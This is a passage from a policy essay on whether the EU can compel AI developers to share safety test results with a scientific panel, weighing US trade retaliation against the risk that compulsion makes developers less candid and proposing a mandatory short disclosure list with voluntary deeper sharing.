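American retaliation is a bigger danger to the policy. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose tariffs on countries whose practices it considers unreasonable. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. That December his trade office named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions in return.

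Washington also opposed REACH and complained about it at the World Trade Organization, but the EU kept the law. The EU has less leverage over AI because it needs American models to find flaws in its own software. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the EU was still relying on negotiated access to these models in July 2026. A threat to ban a model that European hospitals use to defend themselves is hard to believe. A coalition would spread the harm from US retaliation among its members, although Washington could still offer one member a deal to leave.

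For a scientific panel, the most important objection is that compulsion may make developers less candid than they are now. An engineer talking to METR can say that a result looks worrying but may be a scoring error. If the recipient can fine her company for an incorrect answer, lawyers will review every sentence. Mondaq advises developers to review their replies thoroughly in this way before sending them. Developers might also share less with a panel if they suspected that regulators would use its report to decide what to ask next.

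However, developers with alarming results were not very candid to begin with. The Commission has also found a way to reward developers that cooperate. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some developers received no request in August because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. A government could reward developers that help a panel in the same way, by requiring a short list of facts from every developer and sending longer questions only to those that had declined to cooperate. The list should include the tests a developer ran, their results and any serious incidents. Sharing tentative explanations and unfinished research would stay voluntary, because a company that fears a fine will stop writing them down.
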